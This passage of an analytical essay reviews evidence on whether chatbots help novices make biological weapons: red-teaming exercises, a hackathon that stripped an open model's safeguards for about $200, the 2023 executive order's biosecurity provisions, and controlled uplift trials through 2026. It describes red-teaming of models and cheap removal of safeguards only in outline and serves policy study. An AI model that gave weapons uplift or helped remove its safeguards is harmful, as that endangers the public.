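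An exercise without a comparison group can also show that a model is able to produce a certain correct answer, since an expert needs to get that answer only once. It doesn't show how often the model gives the answer, or whether a novice would ask the right question and recognise the right reply. If testers fail to get the answer, the model may still be able to produce it, because they may have asked badly.

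Researchers need to compare newer models with older ones to show that ability grows between generations. Gryphon Scientific did this by repeating questions to earlier and later versions. Standard tests allow the same comparison over a longer period, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded substantial advances by language models on tests of biological weapons expertise after May 2024. Officials can learn from such results that uplift may well be higher than it was last year, but not how high it is. A model could double its score on a test and still give people only what a search engine would have given them, perhaps with fewer mistakes.

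### The authors' replies

One of the hackathon's authors answered in the comments under 1a3orn's post, without speaking for the rest of the team. Besides conceding that the paper does not show a significant increase in risk from current open models, the author agreed that a group using only a search engine would have made it much more rigorous. (The team had discussed having one and decided against it "for various reasons".)

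More surprisingly, the author also conceded that the team could perhaps have made its overall argument without running the hackathon, but thought it often isn't clear to policymakers that models can assist non-experts. So the exercise was valuable partly as an illustration for them. That is a legitimate use, but an illustration doesn't make the argument any more likely to be true, and readers who mistake it for a finding will be more confident than they should be.

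The author still defended the claim about future models, which will be more capable and make fewer things up. The comment asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that models will never help with weapons, because AI that speeds up cures for cancer is unlikely to be useless to someone with bad intentions.

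An exercise without a comparison group can't show how large the effect of language models will be, or whether it will favour attackers. 1a3orn expected the models to speed up laboratory work generically, as Excel does, and thought a 40% gain for everyone, terrorists included, would probably be good for the world. Other commenters replied that the worst attacks matter most, since a pandemic could kill vastly more people than the five killed in the 2001 letter attacks, which 1a3orn had used as a comparison. That is a serious point, but it concerns how bad an attack could be, which no chatbot exercise measures.

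Much of the argument made little progress because people kept switching between present and future models. Seger and colleagues wrote that it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could have capabilities that pose extreme risks. In a footnote more than twenty pages later, they wrote that they made no predictions about how risky the next generation would be. The two statements are compatible, because one can prepare for a risk without predicting that it will occur. But 1a3orn replied that the footnote, taken literally, makes the main recommendation close to a truism, because nobody thinks a developer should release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits.

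The critics also moved between claims about current chatbots and claims about future ones. Showing that the chatbots of 2023 added little to a search engine does not refute a claim about the chatbots of 2026, and 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction. A forecast is easier to test if it has a date. Amodei gave the Senate a timeframe of two to three years, so later studies could show that his forecast was wrong. Soice and colleagues predicted that pandemic agents would become widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", and it is much harder to say what evidence would count against that.

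The hackathon's author also objected to the comparison with a search engine, arguing that a model is useful because it can tutor a person through difficult concepts and the fine points of an experiment, as a cheap expert would, while a search engine only finds pages. Another commenter argued that small inconveniences put people off, so making information easier to use can matter even if it was always available.

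The tutoring argument is probably right about why people like chatbots, but it doesn't justify leaving out the control group. If tutoring helps, people with a tutor should do better than people without one, and a controlled trial would detect the difference. 1a3orn answered the argument differently, by imagining that nobody had invented modern web search until 2020. A worried biologist could then have written the same paragraph about search engines, which also save people from scouring printed journals, and few readers would have concluded that governments should outlaw them. The thought experiment shows that convenience alone doesn't justify a ban, though convenience could still do harm.

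There was also the reply that some of the evidence is an information hazard. A SecureBio employee wrote in the comments that people who work on biological risk have reached their views partly through things they can't share, such as realistic routes by which a non-expert could succeed. The same commenter saw the weakness in this: somebody who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and outsiders can't point out the mistake. (How officials should handle secret evidence is a separate problem.)

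Secrecy is a poor excuse for the missing control group. Researchers can publish two groups' scores without publishing their answers, as RAND and OpenAI did soon afterwards. The hackathon's author even thought that leaving out the dangerous details might make it possible to run a control group later, since new participants couldn't read the solution in the paper. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the blocker principle, because a detailed public account of which steps stop attackers, and why, would help attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential for this reason. The public can therefore expect good evidence on substitution, but should probably expect incomplete evidence on the blocker.

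### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skill?

The best-developed argument about what stops attackers concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, made it in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Her research suggests that each stage of making a biological weapon takes different, highly trained specialists. She argued that AI might one day replace some of their work but can't reproduce the practical wisdom gained in a laboratory, and that this wisdom matters a great deal in biology because living material is so fragile. She also thought that people forecasting a technology tend to imagine smooth progress and forget the difficulties its users face.

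Semafor put the opposing view to Casagrande, who said that the models were developing extremely fast and were already much better at science than expected. That is relevant to how much a model knows, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point was that some skills aren't passed on through text at all, and a model that knows more science doesn't necessarily solve that problem.

Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into kinds, which could help narrow the disagreement. A chatbot may be largely unable to teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. But a person or a model could explain the small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has bothered to write down. A model might also help with projects that need knowledge from several fields, which one person rarely has. The hackathon's author recalled mostly asking a senior student which procedure to use when new to a laboratory, and thought that a chatbot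 could now answer many of those questions.

The historical evidence can be read either way. Sandbrink discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. The scientist may have misunderstood something basic about one of the agents, which a chatbot could have explained. With another agent, he had the written procedures and still couldn't make them work. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped by troubleshooting, while a sceptic would attribute the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge.

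In a 2025 RAND paper answering the sceptics, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI developers' safety assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. They described people without formal training who had completed difficult technical tasks by following written instructions, and argued that much of what success requires can be put into words. They also put questions to several recent models and judged that the models could accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory task.

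The historical cases are good evidence against the claim that nobody can do such things from text. They are weaker evidence about how often people succeed, since those who tried and failed leave fewer traces. The test of the models again had no comparison group, and nobody followed the instructions in a lab. Using the reply to show that chatbots are dangerous also raises a problem. If written instructions are enough, those already in print may be enough too, so the case for uplift has to rest on the model's ability to adapt them and correct mistakes. Evidence that text is enough therefore makes the blocker principle easier to satisfy but may make substitution harder to satisfy.

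An experiment can directly measure how much a model helps novices by comparing what they manage to do in a laboratory with and without it. In 2026, Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz reported a trial of this design with 153 novices.

### A fuller test of marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned objections like 1a3orn's into a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied it to seven papers, each on a different kind of misuse, with the hackathon paper representing biosecurity.

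| Step | What an analysis should explain | Their assessment of the hackathon paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Who would do harm, with what resources, and how | Clear: untrained individuals obtain a pandemic pathogen |
| **Existing risk** | How much risk there is without open models | Missing |
| **Existing defences** | What already protects society, and how well | Partial: some obstacles, but not controls on materials or how well defences work |
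| **Marginal risk** | What open models add | Missing: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence about closed models' safeguards |
| **Ease of defence** | Whether new or better defences could cope | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| **Uncertainty** | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Missing: no analysis of how capabilities would develop |

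Only one of the seven papers, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, dealt fully with every step. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a study with a gap is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough on its own to show that open models have increased the risk to society.

The framework improves on 1a3orn's two principles by requiring people to state what they are comparing a model with. The internet is one possible baseline, but somebody deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to know how risky it would be to keep the weights private and sell access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail too. A model could give people a large advantage over a search engine but hardly any over the closed models already on sale, in which case restricting only open models would achieve little.

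The gap under "uncertainty" may be the most damaging one for the hackathon paper. Once the authors had clarified that their conclusion was about future models, their argument depended mostly on assumptions about how those models would develop. A control group would have filled the gap under "marginal risk" for Llama 2, but that was no longer the model they were worried about.

Kapoor and colleagues also noted that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it can't settle whether to release one, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. They wanted policymakers to fund independent research and to consider further measures once it had shown that the marginal risk was large enough for concern. That order makes sense if the research comes before the models. But a developer can't recall weights after release, and evidence on the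 marginal risk of a model that doesn't exist yet can only be a forecast.

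## How far the exercises shaped the 2023 measures

The claim that the exercises shaped an executive order by frightening officials is causal and needs its own evidence. That evidence would have to show that officials heard about an exercise while they could still change the text, and that they wrote something different because of it.

The claim that an exercise shaped a provision is *documented* if an official or a draft connects the two. It is *plausible* if the timing and content fit but nobody involved has confirmed it, and *unsupported* if the timing and content suggest a different source.

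### Warnings that came first

Matheny testified to the Senate on 8 March 2023, three months before the MIT paper appeared. He listed eight things that national security agencies could do about AI. Seven concerned matters such as cyber defence, technical standards and the tracking of computing hardware. The eighth was to invest more in biosecurity, because AI might be used to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He cited no test of a chatbot, and none of his footnotes was about biology.

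Matheny's worry also differed from the MIT students'. *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* (Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, 2024) distinguishes AI that lowers the barriers for non-experts from AI that raises the "ceiling" of harm by helping to create worse weapons. The classroom exercise and the hackathon were about the barriers, whereas Matheny was talking about the ceiling, which depends much more on biological design tools and on people who know how to use them. Amodei blurred this distinction in July when he told senators that Matheny had mentioned "some similar concerns".

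People interested in AI and national security had also been working in the White House since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Matheny held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who became one of Biden's AI advisers. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had answered only to the President and senior White House staff.

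One account of why Biden issued the order does not involve biology. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), showed him ChatGPT about six months before he signed it. According to the press profile *Arati Prabhakar*, they had the chatbot explain an obscure legal case to a first-grader and then turn it into a legal brief and a song, and Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it. He was therefore asking about the technology in the spring, before anyone had published any of the biological exercises.

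### The box of test tubes

The White House briefing is the most direct contact between an exercise and the government. According to *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, ChatGPT gave Esvelt accurate instructions for assembling the pathogen, and he packed the unassembled pieces in test tubes. Bloomberg Law reports that Casagrande carried in the box and that the chatbot gave the recipe to him, not Esvelt.

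Either Esvelt, a genetic engineer, or Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, asked the questions, and both knew the subject extremely well. The demonstration therefore could not show what a novice would have managed, or what either man could have done using only a library. It was weaker evidence of uplift than the MIT class, whose participants at least had no scientific training.

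But the officials saw test tubes as well as a transcript. The box showed that somebody could obtain the ingredients, which would be worrying even if the instructions had come from a textbook. An official could reasonably have left the meeting wanting better checks on the sale of biological materials, whatever they thought of ChatGPT.

The briefing's timing, location and audience make some influence on the order plausible. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the briefing, or an official who remembers changing it. Casagrande could have claimed some credit in December, when describing Gryphon's work to the Senate forum, but the written statement does not mention the briefing.

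### What Congress heard

Amodei told the Senate subcommittee that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find "on Google or in textbooks". This claim about what a search engine can do, like the claims about uplift that Anthropic published the next day, must have rested on the judgement of the company's experts.

The forecast of two to three years came from what Amodei called a "straightforward extrapolation". The written testimony gives the ingredients. It measures the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. At the low end, that gives

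2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

and at the high end

5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

Over two years the product would grow between 32-fold and 400-fold, and over three years between about 180-fold and 8,000-fold. These figures measure growth in a model's inputs. Using them to estimate when models could help make biological weapons also requires knowing how much better a model answers the critical questions when its inputs grow a hundredfold. Gryphon's comparison of older and newer versions was evidence on this point, but senators received only the conclusion in public. Amodei offered any senator a more detailed private briefing.

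The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, dropped some of the forecast's qualifications when he summarized the witnesses' submissions at the start of the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that a number of witnesses had put the timeline at two years for some of the most severe biological dangers, and added, "It may be shorter." Amodei had written of a substantial risk in two to three years if developers did not put safeguards in place. Biology did not dominate the hearing, however. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to elections, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began by asking how much of Anthropic belonged to Google.

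The testimony could have affected the executive order only indirectly, because Senate subcommittees do not draft executive orders. It also came four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments with AI companies, too late to affect them. The private briefings are more likely to have influenced policy. Amodei said that Anthropic had recently briefed government officials, and Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February, so there was time for the results to reach policymakers. Amodei did not say who the officials were or whether any of them worked on the order.

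Six weeks before Biden signed, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard a much stronger claim. Jeff Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, said that existing models could already assist non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, from the conception to the implementation. Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND who had earlier worked at OSTP and the National Security Council. The testimony cites no test for this claim. It is also hard to square with RAND's own preliminary report, which came out four weeks later and left open whether the models added anything to what was already online. (Read literally, "assist" is a very weak word. A good library can assist a terrorist too.)

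### RAND's part in the drafting

Alstott's testimony matters more because of RAND's other work at the time than because of how senators received it. Interviewed by Schreckinger (2023) for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon discussed his finding that RAND staff, some of whom had come from the Biden administration, had shaped parts of the executive order. In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, the Republican senator Ted Cruz cited Bordelon's reporting that Alstott and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the biosecurity provisions. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The spokesperson told Fox News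 that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts are consistent if Matheny's staff did the work.

Cruz is a hostile source, whose letter treats the order as a plan to control speech, and he also wrote that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The overlap is real, and in one place it is exact. Alstott suggested stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the order used the same number. But most of what Biden signed was weaker than what Alstott had asked for:

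| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners report them; checks on customers cover foreign users |
| Developers of the most powerful models must protect them from theft | Developers must tell the government how they protect them |
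| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must check their customers | The government encourages suppliers to do so |
| Suppliers must screen the sequences that people order | The government encourages it, and federally funded researchers must buy from those who do |

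Alstott does not mention the special threshold for biological models, so that idea must have reached the order some other way or through drafts that RAND did not publish.

RAND's staff could have brought the exercises to the drafters' attention, because RAND was working with Gryphon on its own study and would have known about the red-teaming. But Matheny had set out a concern about AI and biology before there were any exercises to cite, and synthesis screening was a much older idea. If RAND's drafts were as important as Politico reported, the provisions may largely reflect what a small group of specialists already believed.

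Officials have said little that would settle whether the exercises shaped the 2023 measures. AlterNet quotes Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, telling an interviewer that the Biden administration had been "very alert" to the biological capabilities of AI. Buchanan cited the order's "long section on bio" as evidence and mentioned both the risk and the benefits for medical discovery, but named no test or briefing as the reason for the section.

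Vice President Harris's speech, which is sometimes also counted as a sign of the exercises' influence, came two days after Biden signed the order. It is therefore evidence of how the administration explained its policy, but not of where the policy came from. Her warning, quoted by Semafor, about "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions" also sounds more like Matheny's worry than like a student getting tips from a chatbot.

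### What the order required

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) placed nearly all of its duties on government departments. Among the biosecurity provisions, only the reporting rule required private companies to act directly, though screening also reached DNA suppliers through their customers. On the evidence above, no provision has a documented link to an exercise.

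| Provision | Who had to do what | Did it need chatbot uplift to be real? | Claim that the exercises shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports on powerful models** | Within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to make developers report on training, security and safety tests, including tests on biological weapons | Partly; there were other reasons for it | Plausible |
| **Lower threshold for biological models** | The same reports for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the computing power | No; it depended on biological design tools | Unsupported |
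| **Tests and testing tools** | Within 270 days, the standards agency NIST was to start work on benchmarks, and the Energy Department was to plan tools for evaluating models | No | Plausible |
| **Risk evaluation** | Within 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security was to assess how people could misuse AI for weapons, and report to the President | No | Plausible |
| **National Academies study** | Within 120 days, the Defense Department was to sign a contract for it | No | Plausible |
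| **Synthesis screening** | Within 180 days, OSTP was to write a framework; 180 days later, agencies were to make it a condition of research funding | No | Unsupported for the idea, plausible for the timing |
| **Consultation on open-weight models** | Within 270 days, the Commerce Department was to consult the public and report to the President | No | Unsupported |
| **Reviews of government data** | Within 270 days, the government's data officers were to write guidelines for checking data that might help someone make weapons | No; it depended on what the data could teach a model | Unsupported |

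The reporting rule is the measure most plausibly linked to the exercises. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", and the first example in the definition is a model that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. The MIT class, the hackathon and Gryphon had all been investigating much the same risk. Until NIST had written its guidance on testing, developers also had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model lowers the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. Anthropic had done that kind of red-teaming and had briefed officials on it.

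Yet the rule required companies to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run. Amodei had wanted the law to go much further and require models to pass tests before release. The rule also covered software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that might copy themselves. Someone who thought chatbots were no more useful than a search engine for making biological weapons could therefore have supported the rule for cybersecurity reasons, though they would have removed biology from the list.

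### The thousandfold difference

For most models, the duty to report began at 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data it began at 10²³. The order also made owners report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which allows a rough comparison. Running flat out, such a cluster would take

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds

or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the general threshold. It would reach the biological one in 1,000 seconds, which is under seventeen minutes.

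The lower number makes sense for biological design tools, which are generally much smaller than chatbots and would have fallen below the general threshold. Esvelt and colleagues gave this interpretation when they asked NIST for standards specific to design tools. But the exercises had tested only chatbots, and a chatbot trained on general text would not have counted as a biological model under this rule, however good it was at biology. Even a perfect controlled trial of chatbots in the summer of 2023 would therefore not have helped decide whether 10²³ was the right number.

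The rule also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires training on broad data and at least tens of billions of parameters. Many biological models meet neither condition. The drafters seem to have added a concern about biology to a rule written for a different concern, though this is a guess from the text.

### Provisions for finding out

Three of the provisions were meant to gather evidence. Homeland Security had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, consider how AI could counter such threats as well as create them, and recommend any regulation it thought necessary. The Energy Department had to build tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. The phrase closely resembles the way Amodei had argued in July. His argument may well have influenced the wording, but officials could easily have seen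 without it that models would improve.

The National Academies got a broader assignment, which was to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, the possible consequences of training models on the government's own biological data, and how AI could reduce the risks. Chatbots fall under the first part, but the order singles out generative models trained on biological data there. Even if a demonstration with ChatGPT prompted the study, its assigned scope extended well beyond ChatGPT.

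Three months after the order, Esvelt and two colleagues at SecureBio wrote to NIST that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk", citing the first controlled studies, from RAND and OpenAI. They still wanted more testing, including of models with their safeguards removed, because the models were advancing rapidly. Their concession fits poorly with the box of test tubes, but it doesn't undermine the provisions for testing.

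### Screening

Synthesis screening is the measure people most often connect with the exercises, but it also has the longest history independent of them. Calls for it date from 2006. According to CSET, the government issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and updated it in 2023. OSTP published its framework in April 2024 in response to the order, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in its *Public Comment Response to RFI* that the framework built on longstanding voluntary commitments.

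The drafters gave AI as a reason, writing that it could "substantially" increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA and RNA. But that risk already existed without AI, and for some supporters it was reason enough. When members of the U.S. Congress (2024) wrote to Prabhakar in support of the screening provisions, their stated reasons were advances in biotechnology and the spread of high-containment laboratories. In a later letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) argued for screening because AI tools can design molecules and proteins and because people can order DNA by post.

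So the exercises cannot have been the source of the idea, but they may have helped get it into the 2023 order on artificial intelligence. Soice and colleagues had recommended screening in June, Alstott did so in September, and Esvelt, who had prepared the box, was giving screening software away. Rules about buying DNA do not obviously belong in an order on artificial intelligence, so somebody had to persuade the drafters to include them. A chatbot that gives out a recipe makes the connection memorable. Design tools offered an equally good argument for it, which Matheny had already made in his testimony.

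The influence of Covid-19 is harder to judge. Officials had seen how much harm a pandemic can do, and Congress had since created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, whose director was among those due to receive the National Academies study. The pandemic probably made every warning about pathogens more persuasive, including those from chatbot exercises. But it would have done so whether the study behind a warning was good or bad, and it doesn't explain why the government acted in October 2023 rather than a year or two earlier.

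### Open models and government data

The dates make it doubtful that the hackathon prompted the order's consultation on open-weight models. The order does name the removal of safeguards as a security risk, and the hackathon's organisers had removed them for about $200. But Gopal and colleagues published their preprint in the same month that Biden signed the order, and specialists already knew that safeguards could be removed cheaply. At the July hearing, in answer to a question about elections, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told senators that people could cheaply retrain a published model for a harmful purpose, and suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more of the large ones. In expert notes on the order from the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre likewise explained the wording of the order's definition by noting that anyone can easily train safeguards away for a few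 hundred dollars.

The exercises were enough evidence to justify a consultation on open models. The Commerce Department had to ask about the models' benefits as well as their risks, and about voluntary measures as well as regulation.

The provision on government data is the furthest from anything the exercises tested. Its drafters worried that data which is harmless alone might become dangerous when combined with other data or used to train a model. Having a student question a finished chatbot provides no evidence about either risk.

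If the exercises affected the order as a whole, they probably did so by shifting its emphasis toward biology. Section 4.4 deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, but "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Amodei had told the Senate that similar misuse might be possible with chemical and nuclear weapons, but he had results only for biology. The pandemic and twenty years of biosecurity advocacy could also explain this emphasis, but in 2023 biology was the field in which people had demonstrations.

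## What controlled studies found from 2024 to 2026

The first two controlled studies came out three months after Biden signed the order, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Researchers have since run larger trials with much more capable models, and the results for written problems have differed from those for laboratory work.

### Two small studies of the 2023 models

Mouton and colleagues had RAND's eight experts score each plan independently, then meet for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained why, followed by the expert who had given the highest. After a discussion, everyone scored the plan again. On the scale from 1 to 9, the four teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Teams with one of the two models averaged 3.64 (0.12 points higher, p = 0.87), and teams with the other averaged 2.96 (0.56 points lower, p = 0.25).

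The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Here, even the larger difference would occur a quarter of the time by chance alone.

Mouton and colleagues looked for explanations of the null result in the chat logs and debriefings. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on ordinary searching. The other answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers, and one team suspected that the model had slowed them down. The models' safeguards may therefore partly explain the result, along with gaps in their knowledge.

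Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Of the three extra teams, the two with operational experience but little biology came last and third from last among the fifteen, despite having a model. The team with deep expertise in language models came first, with a score of 5.24. But its members got their biology mostly from published research, and the experts did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

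RAND published every team's score, so readers can calculate how large an effect the study might have missed. For the first model, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better. On RAND's scale, two points separate a plan with "multiple flaws" from one with "only minor flaws". For both models together, the average difference was −0.22 (p = 0.64), with an interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 1.4 points.

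The result counts against a very large gain, but it hardly distinguishes a modest gain from none. RAND's main conclusion, that planning an attack lay "beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models, is a stronger claim. It has some separate support, because none of the fifteen plans, made with or without a model, reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The differences for students were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant,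 and OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift".

All four differences favoured GPT-4, which is some evidence that it helped. The four figures are closer to two pieces of evidence, though, because people who answer more completely also tend to answer more accurately. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which means the average person with the model outscores nearly four in five of those without it. The trial could easily have missed a smaller difference.

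### Models that outscore virologists

Neither study provides much evidence about later models, which soon did far better on tests. The best-known test in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions from their own specialties.

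The result mattered because companies could no longer cite their models' poor performance on such tests as a reason not to worry, although the test didn't measure uplift. By 2026, models that anyone can download had also outscored the experts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, gives results on a newer version of the test, for the 107 questions that don't require images. Human experts had scored 21%, Beam scored 52%, and the best of the thirteen models scored 56%.

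Anthropic meanwhile ran its own controlled trials before releasing new models. Zhang reports that novices with Claude 3.7 or Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Uplift trials in this period were small, some with eight to ten participants.

Anthropic also tested experts. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who had the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written task about reconstructing a virus as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. These scores are hard to check because outsiders can't inspect the plans, but a company has little reason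 to exaggerate a result that obliges it to restrict its own product.

### Novices at the bench

All of these trials stopped at written answers. The first published attempt to measure uplift in a working laboratory was tiny. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and five also had ChatGPT with the o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, against one of the five without it. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time. (The paper's totals after a second attempt don't add up. It describes one further success in the control group, which would make two, but gives the total as three.)

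Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't measure what people could do alone. The researchers' observations were more useful than the figures. When they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, it repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. That problem seemed to go away with o1, though some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how uplift happens and not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. That is sensible advice for a study of ten people, but researchers still need to measure how large the effect is.

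Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues gave participants up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a description of each goal, but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

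The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.76). The data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly 12% with models against 6.6% without), and only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the task is hard enough, a study with 153 people can lack statistical power, just as one with twelve teams can.

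Other measurements favoured the group with models. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Participants with models also completed this task about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. A statistical analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

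Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after they had the main result, and with so many comparisons, one or two would probably favour the models by chance. The 21 steps also provide less evidence than 21 independent tests would, because a person who gives up early fails every later step of the task. But the results all lean towards a benefit, and a modest one seems more likely than none. If the pooled estimate were right for the core tasks, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to a little over 9%.

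### Why the models didn't help more

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers an alternative to the natural explanation that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which no chatbot could give them. The researchers, from RAND and SecureBio (the non-profit connected with the 2023 hackathon), went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the task of assembling pieces of DNA. To succeed at it, a participant first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method by reading sequences on a screen.

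In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who had ordered materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 made the correct product, so the others seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had used the right pieces, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method.

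Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad advice from the models was evidently a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and that the people using them requested the right materials about as often as everyone else.

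Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial might find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on examining the models' advice, and nobody has run a new laboratory trial to see what novices would do with better advice.

No later laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage. One reason for the delay is that trials are slow. A member of the Active Site trial team wrote in METR's account that four people worked on the study for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The study cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology test questions cost.

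### The same generation of models on a computer

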